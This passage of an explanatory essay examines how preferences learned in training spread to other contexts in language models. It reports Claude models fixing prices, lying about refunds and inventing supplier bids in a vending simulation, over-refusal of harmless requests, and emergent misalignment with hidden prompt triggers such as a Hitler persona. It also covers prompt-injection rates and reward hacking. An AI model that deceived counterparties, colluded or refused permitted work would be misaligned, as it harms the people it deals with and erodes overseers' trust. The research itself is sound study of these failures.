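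OpenAI also tracked the mentions during training, in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To use invented figures, if training tripled both rates, from 1% to 3% of Nerdy samples and from 0.013% to 0.039% of the others, nearly all the extra mentions would appear under the Nerdy prompt. But in the choice model, tripling the rate of a rare event adds about 1.1 to its score, whatever the starting rate. Training would therefore have added the same bias in both contexts, on top of a large difference that the prompt had already created.

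The 78-fold gap in real use therefore makes the goblins look dependent on context, but the change that training made looks nearly independent of it. That change is more relevant to the scope of the learned preference, though it was measured in training samples rather than in real use.

Later training made the habit harder to interpret. OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
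2. Some of the rewarded answers contain creature words.
3. The model uses those words more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of these answers as examples for fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes more likely to use the words again.

The loop makes the case a poor test of simplicity bias. If the fine-tuning examples include goblins in ordinary conversations, even a learner with no preference for simple rules will learn to mention them there. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, but its account doesn't give the share from outside the Nerdy personality. The rates tracked during training are better evidence of direct transfer, because the reward never applied to the samples without the prompt.

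GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did when that personality was not in use. OpenAI had by then removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, stating the condition that training had failed to teach. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which tells the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question.

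### Business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Goblin metaphors do little harm, but Anthropic found a more serious side effect in Claude Opus 4.7. It had trained the model in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, meaning other AI systems that try to cheat or manipulate it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, says this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", so the company removed the training for Opus 4.8.

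Much of the public evidence comes from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices, and its score is its final bank balance. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by Andon Labs, which runs the test, reports that Opus 4.7 and some other recent Claude models had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon Labs found no instances of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour.

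Opus 4.8 was also worse at business. The table also gives per-attempt success rates for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. These rates were measured with the model reasoning before it acts and without Anthropic's additional safeguards.

| Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Final balance, maximum reasoning effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
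| Final balance, high reasoning effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Successful attacks, coding | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Successful attacks, computer use | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Successful attacks, web browsing | 40.0% | 31.5% |

Anthropic attributes the lower balances to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating. The details from Andon Labs fit this explanation. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also paid suppliers about twice the prices that Opus 4.7 negotiated.

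Forgetfulness might explain about a third of the loss. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it more often ran out of room and had to compress its record of earlier events. At high effort, it used about as many as Opus 4.7 did at maximum, and comparing those two settings reduces the gap between the models from $7,945 to $5,150.

The results on prompt injection are harder to connect to the removed training. Opus 4.8 was easier to attack in coding and computer use, as one would expect after removing practice against adversaries. It did better in web browsing, but professional testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, which probably put the older model at a disadvantage.

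This case does not clearly show a preference with wide scope. Vending-Bench is a business simulation with adversarial agents, so dishonesty there falls within the training context or very near it. Training that rewarded profit could have taught the model to lie to suppliers without affecting how it treats anyone else, and such a purely conditional rule would fit the vending results.

Some evidence suggests a wider effect. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 on most of its measures, and about ten times less likely to be overconfident in a test of how it reports on its own work. If removing the business training caused this improvement, dishonesty had spread from commerce to other tasks. But the two models differed in many other ways, and where Anthropic describes removing the training, it doesn't describe the comparison that led it to blame that training.

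Later models complicate this account. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June, again lied in negotiations. In separate business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 set a record on the benchmark while inventing supplier bids and ignoring refunds. Neither report shows whether Anthropic had brought back similar training.

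The results also don't show that a good negotiator has to be dishonest. Fable 5 lied and colluded but earned less than Opus 4.7. In a competitive version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished ahead of both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 without ever accepting an offer to fix prices. A model can evidently be commercially skilled without being willing to collude, even if Anthropic's original training had taught the two together.

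The reasons models gave for behaving well may also matter for scope. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical deal, it usually seemed to be avoiding the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. A model that avoids collusion only when it expects a penalty has learned a conditional rule, and it could stop behaving well where it expects none.

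### Refusals of harmless requests

Safety training rewards models for refusing harmful requests. The learned preference often extends to harmless requests that look similar, which researchers call over-refusal or false refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. It explains that strengthening safety training to catch more harmful requests may also make models refuse more harmless ones like this.

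One-sided data could easily cause this. In a simple safety dataset, every prompt containing "kill" or "shoot" might be harmful, with a refusal as the correct answer. The labels would then fit both a rule to refuse prompts containing those words and a rule to refuse prompts with harmful intent.

The two-weight derivation from the simplicity view suggests how training would divide the increase in refusal score between the word and the harmful intent. Suppose a model starts with a refusal score of −3, so it refuses about 5% of ordinary prompts, and training continues until harmful prompts score 4, so it refuses 98% of them. The word and the intent together must add 7 to the score. If the word's signal has size 1 and the signal for harmful intent has size s, the word contributes 7 / (1 + s²).

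| Signal for harmful intent (s) | Score added by the word | Refusal of a harmless prompt with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 9% |

All three models refuse harmful prompts equally often. Ordinary training on helpful answers keeps them from refusing everything, but it won't correct the weight on the word unless the training data includes harmless prompts containing that word. The table also implies that a model with a clearer representation of intent should refuse fewer harmless requests after the same safety training.

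Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, provide evidence that models rely on such surface cues. They split the answers in a safety dataset into a standard refusal statement and a rationale, which explains why the request is harmful. Training on the rationales alone reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level. They conclude that the refusal statements had encouraged the model's reliance on superficial features. A likely reason is that one stock sentence fits every harmful prompt, so the model can learn to produce it whenever an alarming word appears. To explain why a request is harmful, the model has to use more of the request's content.

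The extent of false refusal depends heavily on the model and the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested several open-weight models, some of them old, on three tasks. On the offensiveness task, with prompts that did not force an answer, false refusal rates ranged from 40% for Gemma2-9B to 74% for Llama2-13B. Rates were lower on the politeness task, and false refusals had less effect on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The preference for refusing was therefore strongest where the subject was closest to harmful language, as the similarity view predicts.

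Models also tended to refuse less when the prompt required an answer. An instruction about the form of the reply doesn't make the content safer, so some refusals probably reflected a weak preference that a little pressure could outweigh. A test that always requires an answer would not detect those refusals.

Newer models seem to refuse harmless requests less often, although developers use different tests, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Anthropic reports a lower rate of such refusals for Opus 4.8 than for Opus 4.7, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes very low rates of over-refusal in the areas it covers, such as user wellbeing and political bias.

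Greater capability hasn't removed the problem in every area. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude models harmless tasks in AI safety research, which often involves discussing sabotage and deception. Opus 4.8 almost never refused outright but partly refused 14.1% of the time, about the same as Opus 4.7. The more capable Mythos Preview partly refused 33.3% of the time. It should have refused less than the weaker models if refusals depended only on how clearly a model represents the user's intent. Mythos Preview may have had different safety training or been more sensitive to possible misuse.

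### Caution with money

Safety training may also affect choices unrelated to harmful requests. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the attitudes of 50 language models to financial risk using five tasks, each repeated 100 times per model. In one, the model receives $10 and can bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much. In the others, the model answers direct questions about its attitude to risk, chooses among six investments with different levels of risk, or makes a realistic choice of assets.

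Models with higher scores for ethics and safety tended to avoid risk. This correlation could have many causes, since developers who invest heavily in safety training may also differ from others in other ways. The researchers therefore fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Qwen, on examples of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour, and repeated the risk tasks. A 10% increase in ethics scores went with a 2% to 8% reduction in appetite for risk, so a model that had bet $5 would bet between $4.60 and $4.90.

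Some of the changes were much larger, and in some cases a fine-tuned model invested nothing. The added caution persisted even when the prompt told the model to like risk. The researchers also had models forecast companies' investment from transcripts of the companies' calls with shareholders and analysts. Light or moderate alignment training sometimes made the forecasts more accurate, but heavier training made them consistently too low, so the caution had spread from the models' own choices to their predictions of companies' choices.

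The experiment supports the claim that this fine-tuning changed the models' answers about risk, but the claim that *ethics* makes models cautious is an interpretation. Fine-tuning changed the ethics and risk scores together, and both changes may have come from something else in the examples, such as a habit of hedging or warning people about dangers. To separate these explanations, a researcher could train one model on ethical answers that recommend bold action and another on cautious answers with no ethical content.

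The betting task has a problem of its own. On the usual reading, each dollar staked returns an average profit of about 15 cents:

0.33 × 2.50 − 0.67 × 1.00 ≈ 0.155

But a model could take "win two and a half times the amount" to include the original stake. The bet would then lose 17.5 cents per dollar on average, and even a risk-neutral model should stake nothing. A change in how models read the question could therefore look like a change in their preferences. The other tasks don't share this ambiguity, so it can't explain the whole result.

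It is also debatable whether greater caution would be a mistake, since a developer who wants a model to protect users from harm might approve of care with users' savings. The low forecasts are more clearly a fault, because a prediction of what a company will spend should not depend on how much the model would like it to spend.

### Doing nothing and saying no

A University College London study found a different kind of caution in four older models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. The researchers gave the models moral dilemmas and compared their answers with people's, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

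The choice model gives only a rough estimate of how strong these preferences are, because the figures are averages over several models and dilemmas. Suppose a model has a preference h for helping others and a preference i for inaction. When helping means doing nothing, the preferences add, and σ(h + i) = 99.25% gives h + i = 4.9. When helping requires action, they oppose each other, and σ(h − i) = 50% gives h − i = 0. Both preferences are then about 2.4. The model's even split in the second case would come from two fairly strong preferences cancelling out. People split evenly in both cases, which suggests that neither preference had much effect on average.

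The researchers found a separate bias towards the word "no". A model might answer "no" both when asked whether it would leave a meeting to help a roommate and when asked whether it would stay. If it answered "no" 70% of the time to each question, it would appear to choose helping 30% of the time under the first wording and 70% under the second. The choice model represents this pattern as no preference about helping and a bias of 0.85 towards "no". Someone who tested only one wording would mistake that bias for a moral opinion.

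In the study, the gap between opposite wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the models. The dilemmas for this part came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, so they resemble questions users might ask a chatbot.

The paper suggests that companies introduced or amplified this bias when they fine-tuned the models to behave as a good chatbot should. This is plausible, and 404 Media reports it tentatively. Safety training contains many refusals, which are also consistent with a general preference for negative answers. But comparing finished models with people can't establish the cause. Pretraining text could contain the same bias, for instance because people who ask whether they were wrong tend to describe themselves favourably. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning would show when the bias appeared, and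 varying the number of refusals in the training data would show whether they were responsible.

### Evidence from models already in use

These cases show that preferences can spread during commercial training, which mixes different data and objectives. Laboratory studies leave some doubt about this because their datasets are usually small and extreme. OpenAI did not intend to produce goblins, nor Anthropic a dishonest shopkeeper, so neither result depends on a researcher choosing data to provoke it.

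These cases can't show how often preferences spread, because investigators look into behaviour that seems strange or harmful, and nobody writes a report about a preference that stayed where its trainers wanted it. Unwanted spread can also escape notice. OpenAI first measured the rise in the use of "goblin" because one safety researcher had come across the word a few times and asked colleagues to add it to a check of verbal habits. A slight preference for one brand of software or one style of argument might never be noticed.

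Some behaviour is never explained. People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release reported that it sometimes told them to go to bed, which Anthropic calls a strange recurring issue. Perhaps a concern for users' wellbeing had spread from conversations about health to long working sessions. The behaviour could equally have come from stories or chat logs in the pretraining data, and observing it isn't enough to tell which training produced it.

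Knowing what caused a preference to spread may not show which view of scope is correct. Goblins may have spread to Codex because the model had learned a simple rule, because it had adopted a playful speaker's habits, or because coding questions resemble Nerdy conversations. OpenAI also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics. This might suggest that the model had learned a general preference for odd creatures, but the Nerdy reward may have favoured those words directly. To tell these possibilities apart, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with a reward for goblins alone and count how often it mentioned the other creatures.

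## Which training data narrows the scope

If one-sided examples leave the scope of a preference open, a developer who wants a narrow preference has to specify its scope in another way. Documents that explain the intended value can help, but a few contrary demonstrations may outweigh them. Developers more often add examples of how the model should behave in other situations, or change the prompts that accompany the training examples. Both methods can narrow a preference, though the resulting scope may not be what the developer intended.

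### Confining bad medical advice

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, tried to keep a learned behaviour narrow. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and wanted it to give such advice on medical questions while behaving normally on everything else. This setup stands in for cases where a behaviour is useful in one role and dangerous outside it. To show where the behaviour should stop, they had about 300 samples of helpful, harmless and honest (HHH) answers to ordinary requests.

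Mixing these samples into the training data didn't help and slightly lowered the model's alignment on general questions. Giving the samples more weight in the loss did help, but the model then learned less of the medical behaviour. The researchers found a similar trade-off across the methods they tested.

The failure may have occurred because the samples excluded too few rules. As a made-up, simplified example, suppose none of the samples asked for advice. The table shows what four rules would then predict.

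| Rule | Medical question | HHH sample | Question about money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to everything | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| Harmful answers to requests for advice | Harmful | Sound | Harmful |
| Harmful answers except to prompts like the samples | Harmful | Sound | Harmful |
| Harmful answers to medical questions | Harmful | Sound | Sound |

The samples rule out only the first row. The researchers wanted the last row, but the second and third fit the data just as well. They similarly describe their result as overfitting to the samples at the expense of alignment in general. A more varied safety dataset worked better than the HHH samples.

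Two other ways of using the samples achieved the best trade-offs. One was DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. The other penalized the model for changing its predictions on the HHH samples, measuring the change by *KL divergence*, which is how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. One reader of the post was surprised that the penalty beat mixing, since both methods train the model to behave normally on the same prompts. But the penalty gives more information per sample, because it covers the probability of every possible next token and not just the one in the sample.

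In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo et al. (2026) used a KL penalty to obtain the narrow solution described earlier, but the misbehaviour spread again after a little training without the penalty.

### The disagreement over mixing

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues found that mixing benign examples into harmful training data works well (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four harmful datasets and spread benign examples evenly through each one, a method called *interleaving*. The benign examples added 5% to the data. They were a random sample in one version and selected by the researchers in another.

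The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions on the same subject as the harmful data. A good remedy should lower the first percentage without lowering the second.

| Harmful data | General, no remedy | General, random mix | General, selected mix | Same subject, no remedy | Same subject, selected mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
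| Legal | 25.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 18.2 |

Selected examples reduced general misalignment by 94% on average and left the narrow behaviour intact. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern is the same for all four datasets. Random examples also did well, although they made more of the model's answers incoherent on two of the four datasets.

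The researchers scored each benign answer by how much less probable it was under deliberately misaligned models than under an aligned one, and kept the answers with the largest relative gaps. This is close to the Bayesian calculation for contrast examples, since these are roughly the answers with the highest likelihood ratios against a broadly misaligned model. The misaligned models used for scoring had not been trained on the dataset under test, so a developer could choose the examples without knowing what the harmful data would be. The researchers also removed refusals, which scored highly but made the model's answers less coherent.

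In the same study, the KL penalty reduced general misalignment about as much as mixing did, but it also interfered with the intended training. Harmful answers to medical questions fell from 51.7% to 35.8%, and the model didn't learn arithmetic with redefined operators, such as a plus sign with a new meaning. This doesn't contradict the Qwen3 result, because Azarbal and colleagues penalised changes on the HHH samples, while Kaczér and colleagues penalised changes on the training data itself, which directly opposes the behaviour the model is supposed to learn.

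Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, object more generally that when the wanted behaviour is narrow and the unwanted one is its broader form, tests like these make any method that blocks all generalisation look good, even though developers usually want some generalisation. In their own nine set-ups, a model had to learn something that should apply everywhere, such as answering in French, from data that also contained something harmful. A KL penalty on neutral text did worst overall.

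This doesn't explain why mixing failed in one study and worked in another. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) investigated the wider disagreement using Qwen-2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. No single property of the benign data explained it. Much of the disagreement came from the evaluation. The standard questions are short, and longer prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment, so a remedy can look better or worse depending on the length of the test questions.

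The study also identified a region in the model's activations that predicted whether a set of benign data would reduce misalignment. Rewriting benign data to fall within that region substantially reduced misalignment in both models. This fits the similarity view, since the effect depends on where the model represents the examples and not just on whether they are harmless.

### Is narrow training a fair test?

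Some researchers think experiments of this kind exaggerate how far preferences spread. *Narrow finetuning is different* (2025) argues that training on one narrow dataset poorly represents how AI companies train models. During narrow training, most of the model's behaviour has no effect on the loss, so nothing stops it from changing. Ordinary post-training covers many tasks at once, and examples from the other tasks would correct many of the strange side effects.

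The post also argues that narrow training makes its subject unnaturally prominent. One of its authors had trained models to believe false facts, and the models brought these up in loosely related conversations. An informal look at the models' internal activity suggested that the facts were active before anyone asked about them. When the author mixed the training documents with generic text, the new models still believed the facts, but the facts seemed less prominent. Some of the spread in narrow experiments may therefore come from this prominence rather than from the model inferring a general rule.

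The argument has limits, some of which the post acknowledges. Companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data, so the experiments are realistic for those models. A commenter also pointed out that every stage of training after pretraining is fairly narrow. A co-author replied that this is a matter of degree, and that researchers' datasets are narrower still. References to goblins also spread in ChatGPT despite a broad training mix.

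The post suggests adding the narrow data to a broader mix to test directly whether the same side effect still appears.

### Ordinary chat and Python strings

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed in various proportions with ordinary chats answered by GPT-4.1. On the standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

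When the same questions came with a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one trained on 90%. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 31.2% and 43.3%.

The choice model predicts much of this. Ordinary chat comes from outside the training context, where k = 0, so it pushes the unconditional bias b towards zero but does not limit the conditional bias c. For comparison, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% on prompts that resembled code. On the score scale, mixing lowered the tendency to give misaligned answers by at least 4 on ordinary prompts but only about 2 on code-like ones. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed.

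The chat data narrowed the scope, but not to the training context. A question about making a quick buck isn't a programming task, even if the answer is formatted as code. The model seems to have tied its misbehaviour to the appearance of code rather than to requests for code, and the two always occurred together in the training data. Where code appeared, the misbehaviour was as varied as before, and included harmful advice and extreme views on subjects unrelated to programming.

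Contrast examples that closely resemble the harmful ones did not prevent this either. In a version of the earlier experiment with toxic fish recipes, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 20% poisonous fish dishes and 80% harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt said "fishing trip" instead. The training data showed that dishes without fish should be safe, but had no examples of how to respond to someone bored on a fishing trip.

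Training on good behaviour afterwards worked better. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reported that a few hundred benign samples restore a misaligned model. After Dubiński and colleagues trained an insecure-code model on 10,000 HHH samples, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, about ten times as often as without that prompt. The remaining misalignment was small and concentrated in two of the eight questions, and many developers would call the repair a success.

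Dubiński and colleagues cite less reassuring evidence from a more realistic setting. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model that had become misaligned through learning to cheat on its training tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent.

### Prompts that account for the behaviour

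Another remedy adds an instruction to the training prompts and leaves the answers unchanged. In an example from *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters, but the developer wants only the capitals. A system prompt asks for Spanish during training. Once the developer removes it, the model writes in capitals but rarely in Spanish. The prompt can also ask for insecure code or an evil assistant. The method is named after inoculation because asking for the unwanted behaviour during training limits how much of it the model learns.

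The two-weight derivation suggests why this could work. Training changes the unconditional bias in proportion to the model's remaining error, 1 − σ(score). Without the prompt, a model with no preference starts with an error of 0.5. If the prompt's request for Spanish adds 4 to the score by itself, the model already produces Spanish answers and the error starts at 0.018, so training initially changes the bias about 28 times less.

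This also explains why inoculation is known to fail when the model ignores or refuses the instruction. The error stays high, so the model learns the behaviour anyway. Riché and colleagues found that inoculation failed to suppress hate speech in a safety-trained model that had refused to produce it when prompted.

The main objection is that the model may have learned the behaviour but tied it to the training prompt, which researchers call *conditionalisation*. A fixed prompt in every example adds another context signal. Suppose the training context has a signal of size 1 and the total preference is 4, so the unconditional bias is 4 / (1 + 1), or 2. Adding a prompt with a signal of size 3 reduces that bias to 4 / (1 + 1 + 9), or 0.36. The preference still has its full strength when the prompt is present, but a test without the prompt would detect little of it.

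The capitals are wanted behaviour, but they also appear only alongside the prompt, so the model may tie them to it too. Riché and colleagues list this loss of wanted traits among the method's known drawbacks.

Dubiński and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of conditionalisation. They used a dataset in which 90 answers matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, and all 90 prompts asked for the same unusual format. After ordinary training, models asked for their name in this format identified as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then inoculated ten more models by training them with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that prompt, seven identified as Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With it, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked.

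Some related prompts also brought the persona back, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Because an instruction and its opposite both had this effect, the condition probably involved the prompt's wording rather than its meaning. The results varied greatly between training runs. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, the persona returned only for very similar prompts.

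The finding also weakens one piece of evidence for the speaker view, namely the result that insecure code caused no broad misalignment when the prompts asked for it. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that the prompts requested for teaching purposes. When they framed their questions as preparation for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed almost no effect. In GPT-4.1, the innocent explanation in the training prompts may therefore have confined the misalignment to similar contexts instead of preventing it.

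Inoculation can still be useful. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it reduced misalignment from cheating by 75% to 90% in a realistic reinforcement-learning set-up, and that Anthropic had begun using it to train Claude. Training in that set-up differs from the experiments above because the model learns from its own answers and reasons before giving them. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, misalignment under the exact inoculation prompt was 11.6% after training on the model's own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. Prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect after the model trained on its own answers.

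Training on written reasoning reduced the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on only the answers reduced it to 6.3%, so most of the improvement did not come from the reasoning.

Riché and colleagues use an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, instead of a prompt. They first train the adapter to produce the unwanted behaviour, then attach it while the model learns the main task and discard it afterwards. This works for behaviours that no prompt can produce, and the simplest version left fewer and weaker hidden triggers than prompting did. However, it also retained less of the wanted behaviour, and the averages are too uncertain to show how much better the method is overall.

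### Clean examples under varied prompts

If every training example carries the inoculation prompt, no example shows how the model should behave without it. To add that information, the method in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) requires a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. These examples get varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted behaviour, and all the others keep the inoculation prompt.

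The researchers tested this on six combinations of model and behaviour. In one, a model had to learn to use technical terms from data in which most examples also contained harmful financial advice. Clean examples made up 5% of each dataset, and the researchers repeated them to fill 25% of the training run. In all six combinations, the unwanted behaviour appeared less often than with standard inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted behaviour.

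Repetition alone doesn't explain the improvement, because results were worse when the researchers repeated the clean examples equally often but added the inoculation prompt to them. The clean examples therefore work partly as a contrast to the prompted ones, showing the model that the unwanted behaviour should stop when the request is absent. Varying the prompts makes it harder for the model to tie the behaviour to one particular wording. The improvement extended to kinds of prompt that the researchers had left out of training.

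Mistakenly labelling a harmful example as clean pairs the unwanted behaviour with an ordinary prompt, which substantially increased the behaviour's spread. Giving the inoculation prompt to a harmless example did little damage. A developer who is unsure whether an example is harmless should therefore leave it out of the clean set, even if that set becomes very small.

The models still misbehaved when someone asked them to, so the researchers tried to restrict the misbehaviour to prompts containing a chosen password. They trained the model to misbehave when the inoculation prompt came with the right password and to behave well when it came with a wrong one. They tested nine wrong passwords and three altered forms of the right one, and all produced much less of the unwanted behaviour than the right password did. The misbehaviour was limited roughly to the prompts the researchers intended, and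 the training data included examples from just outside that range.

### Seeing which policy the reward selects

In most of these experiments, researchers have to infer a model's rule from its answers. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* makes the rule visible by building a model from known rules. The researchers fine-tuned a small Gemma model on transcripts of two invented characters, Alice and Bob, responding to multiple-choice questions that begin with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, and Bob does the reverse. Both give their names first, which shows which policy produced each response.

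After this training, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. The model then responded as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions differed only in their label. The model could still have answered the B questions, but the reward had selected for refusing them.

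The paper also analyses an idealised case in which training changes only the weights of the policies. Each policy has a score, and a higher score gives it a larger weight w. Training changes the scores as follows:

change in a policy's score ∝ w × (its average reward − the average reward of the whole mixture)

Policies that earn less than the maximum reward on the training tasks eventually disappear. The paper proves that if several policies earn the maximum, the ones with larger starting weights keep increasing their lead over the others.

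In this model, reinforcement learning turns a slight initial lean toward a narrow or broad policy into a strong one. Suppose one policy answers only A questions and starts with a weight of 0.3, another answers every question and starts with 0.2, and a third fails on A questions and starts with 0.5. If training uses only A questions, the first two earn the same reward. But by the time the third policy's weight has fallen to 0.01, the odds favoring the narrow policy over the broad one are nearly 5 to 1, up from 1.5 to 1. An ideal Bayesian learner would leave the odds at 1.5 to 1, because the rewards contain no evidence about B questions.

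Training on more contexts extends the learned preference only to those contexts. In another version, the labels were years, and each policy answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. At first, the model mostly followed the policy that stopped at 2024. Training on 2025 questions selected the policy that stopped at 2025, and training on 2026 questions then selected the one that stopped at 2026. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero.

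The experimental setup guaranteed this failure because none of its policies answered 2027 questions. A real model would probably contain a policy that ignores the year, and whether training selected that policy would depend on the policy's starting weight.

### How far a contrast example reaches

Contrast examples can't settle the scope by themselves. Suppose ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the prompt asks for advice or whether it contains code, describe every situation, giving 1,024 kinds. If the original training examples cover one kind and contrast examples cover another 100, a rule that fits all these examples could still apply the preference or not in each of the remaining 923. Two contrast examples were enough to overturn odds of 20 to 1 earlier only because that calculation considered just two rules.

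Learners generalise from contrast examples, so the problem is less severe than the count suggests. Azarbal and colleagues studied how far this generalisation goes by training a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, a user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The data contained no wrong proposals for the model to reject. After training, the model more often confirmed answers it could identify as wrong, mostly in mathematics but also in questions about capital cities and medicine.

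The researchers then added examples in which the model corrected a user, and varied the subject of the corrections. Only corrections about common divisors stopped the model from confirming wrong answers to common-divisor problems. A developer who noticed flattery in one subject and corrected it only there might leave it in place elsewhere.

A toy experiment in the same post shows a similar pattern. The researchers taught a Gemma model to name a colour for each combination of a point and a word, then trained it to reverse the colours for words describing positive emotions. The model reversed the colours for all other categories of word too, so its accuracy on them fell to zero. Adding one word from another category to the training data usually corrected that word and little else. With five words from a category such as foods or animals, the correction began to spread to other categories.

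Random strings of letters were an exception, since a single string restored much of the lost accuracy on other strings. This may be because the strings were so unlike emotion words, though they had also followed a different colour rule from the start. Words for negative emotions, which were the closest in meaning to the words whose colours had changed, were the hardest to correct, and correcting them rarely helped other categories. If language models treat real subjects in the same way, a developer who wants a preference to apply to medicine but not to nutrition will need many examples from nutrition, and examples about poetry or car repair will be a poor substitute.

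## How to measure and predict the scope of a learned preference

A developer who has trained a preference, with or without contrast examples, still needs to find out where it applies. Many of the tests described so far varied the subject of the prompts but not the quality of the options, or relied on one short list of questions. A better test varies subject and quality separately.

### Crossing context with quality

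The tester writes prompts in the training context, a near context that shares some of its features, and a far context that shares few. For a Bioaligned model, these could be engineering problems, questions about farm machinery and questions about medicine. Within each context, the favoured option is clearly better in some prompts, equally good in others and clearly worse in the rest. The tester needs an independent standard of quality, such as the measured strength of two adhesives. The model answers all nine groups of prompts before and after training.

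The percentages in the table are invented results from the choice model. They show how often each of four possible models chooses the favoured option after training. "Worse" means worse by 3, and the near context carries a quarter of the signal for the training context.

| Invented model | Trained, equal | Trained, worse | Near, equal | Near, worse | Far, equal | Far, worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
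| Fair weigher (no bias) | 50% | 5% | 50% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Conditional rule (c = 4) | 98% | 73% | 73% | 12% | 50% | 5% |
| Weak wide bias (b = 1) | 73% | 12% | 73% | 12% | 73% | 12% |
| Strong wide bias (b = 4) | 98% | 73% | 98% | 73% | 98% | 73% |

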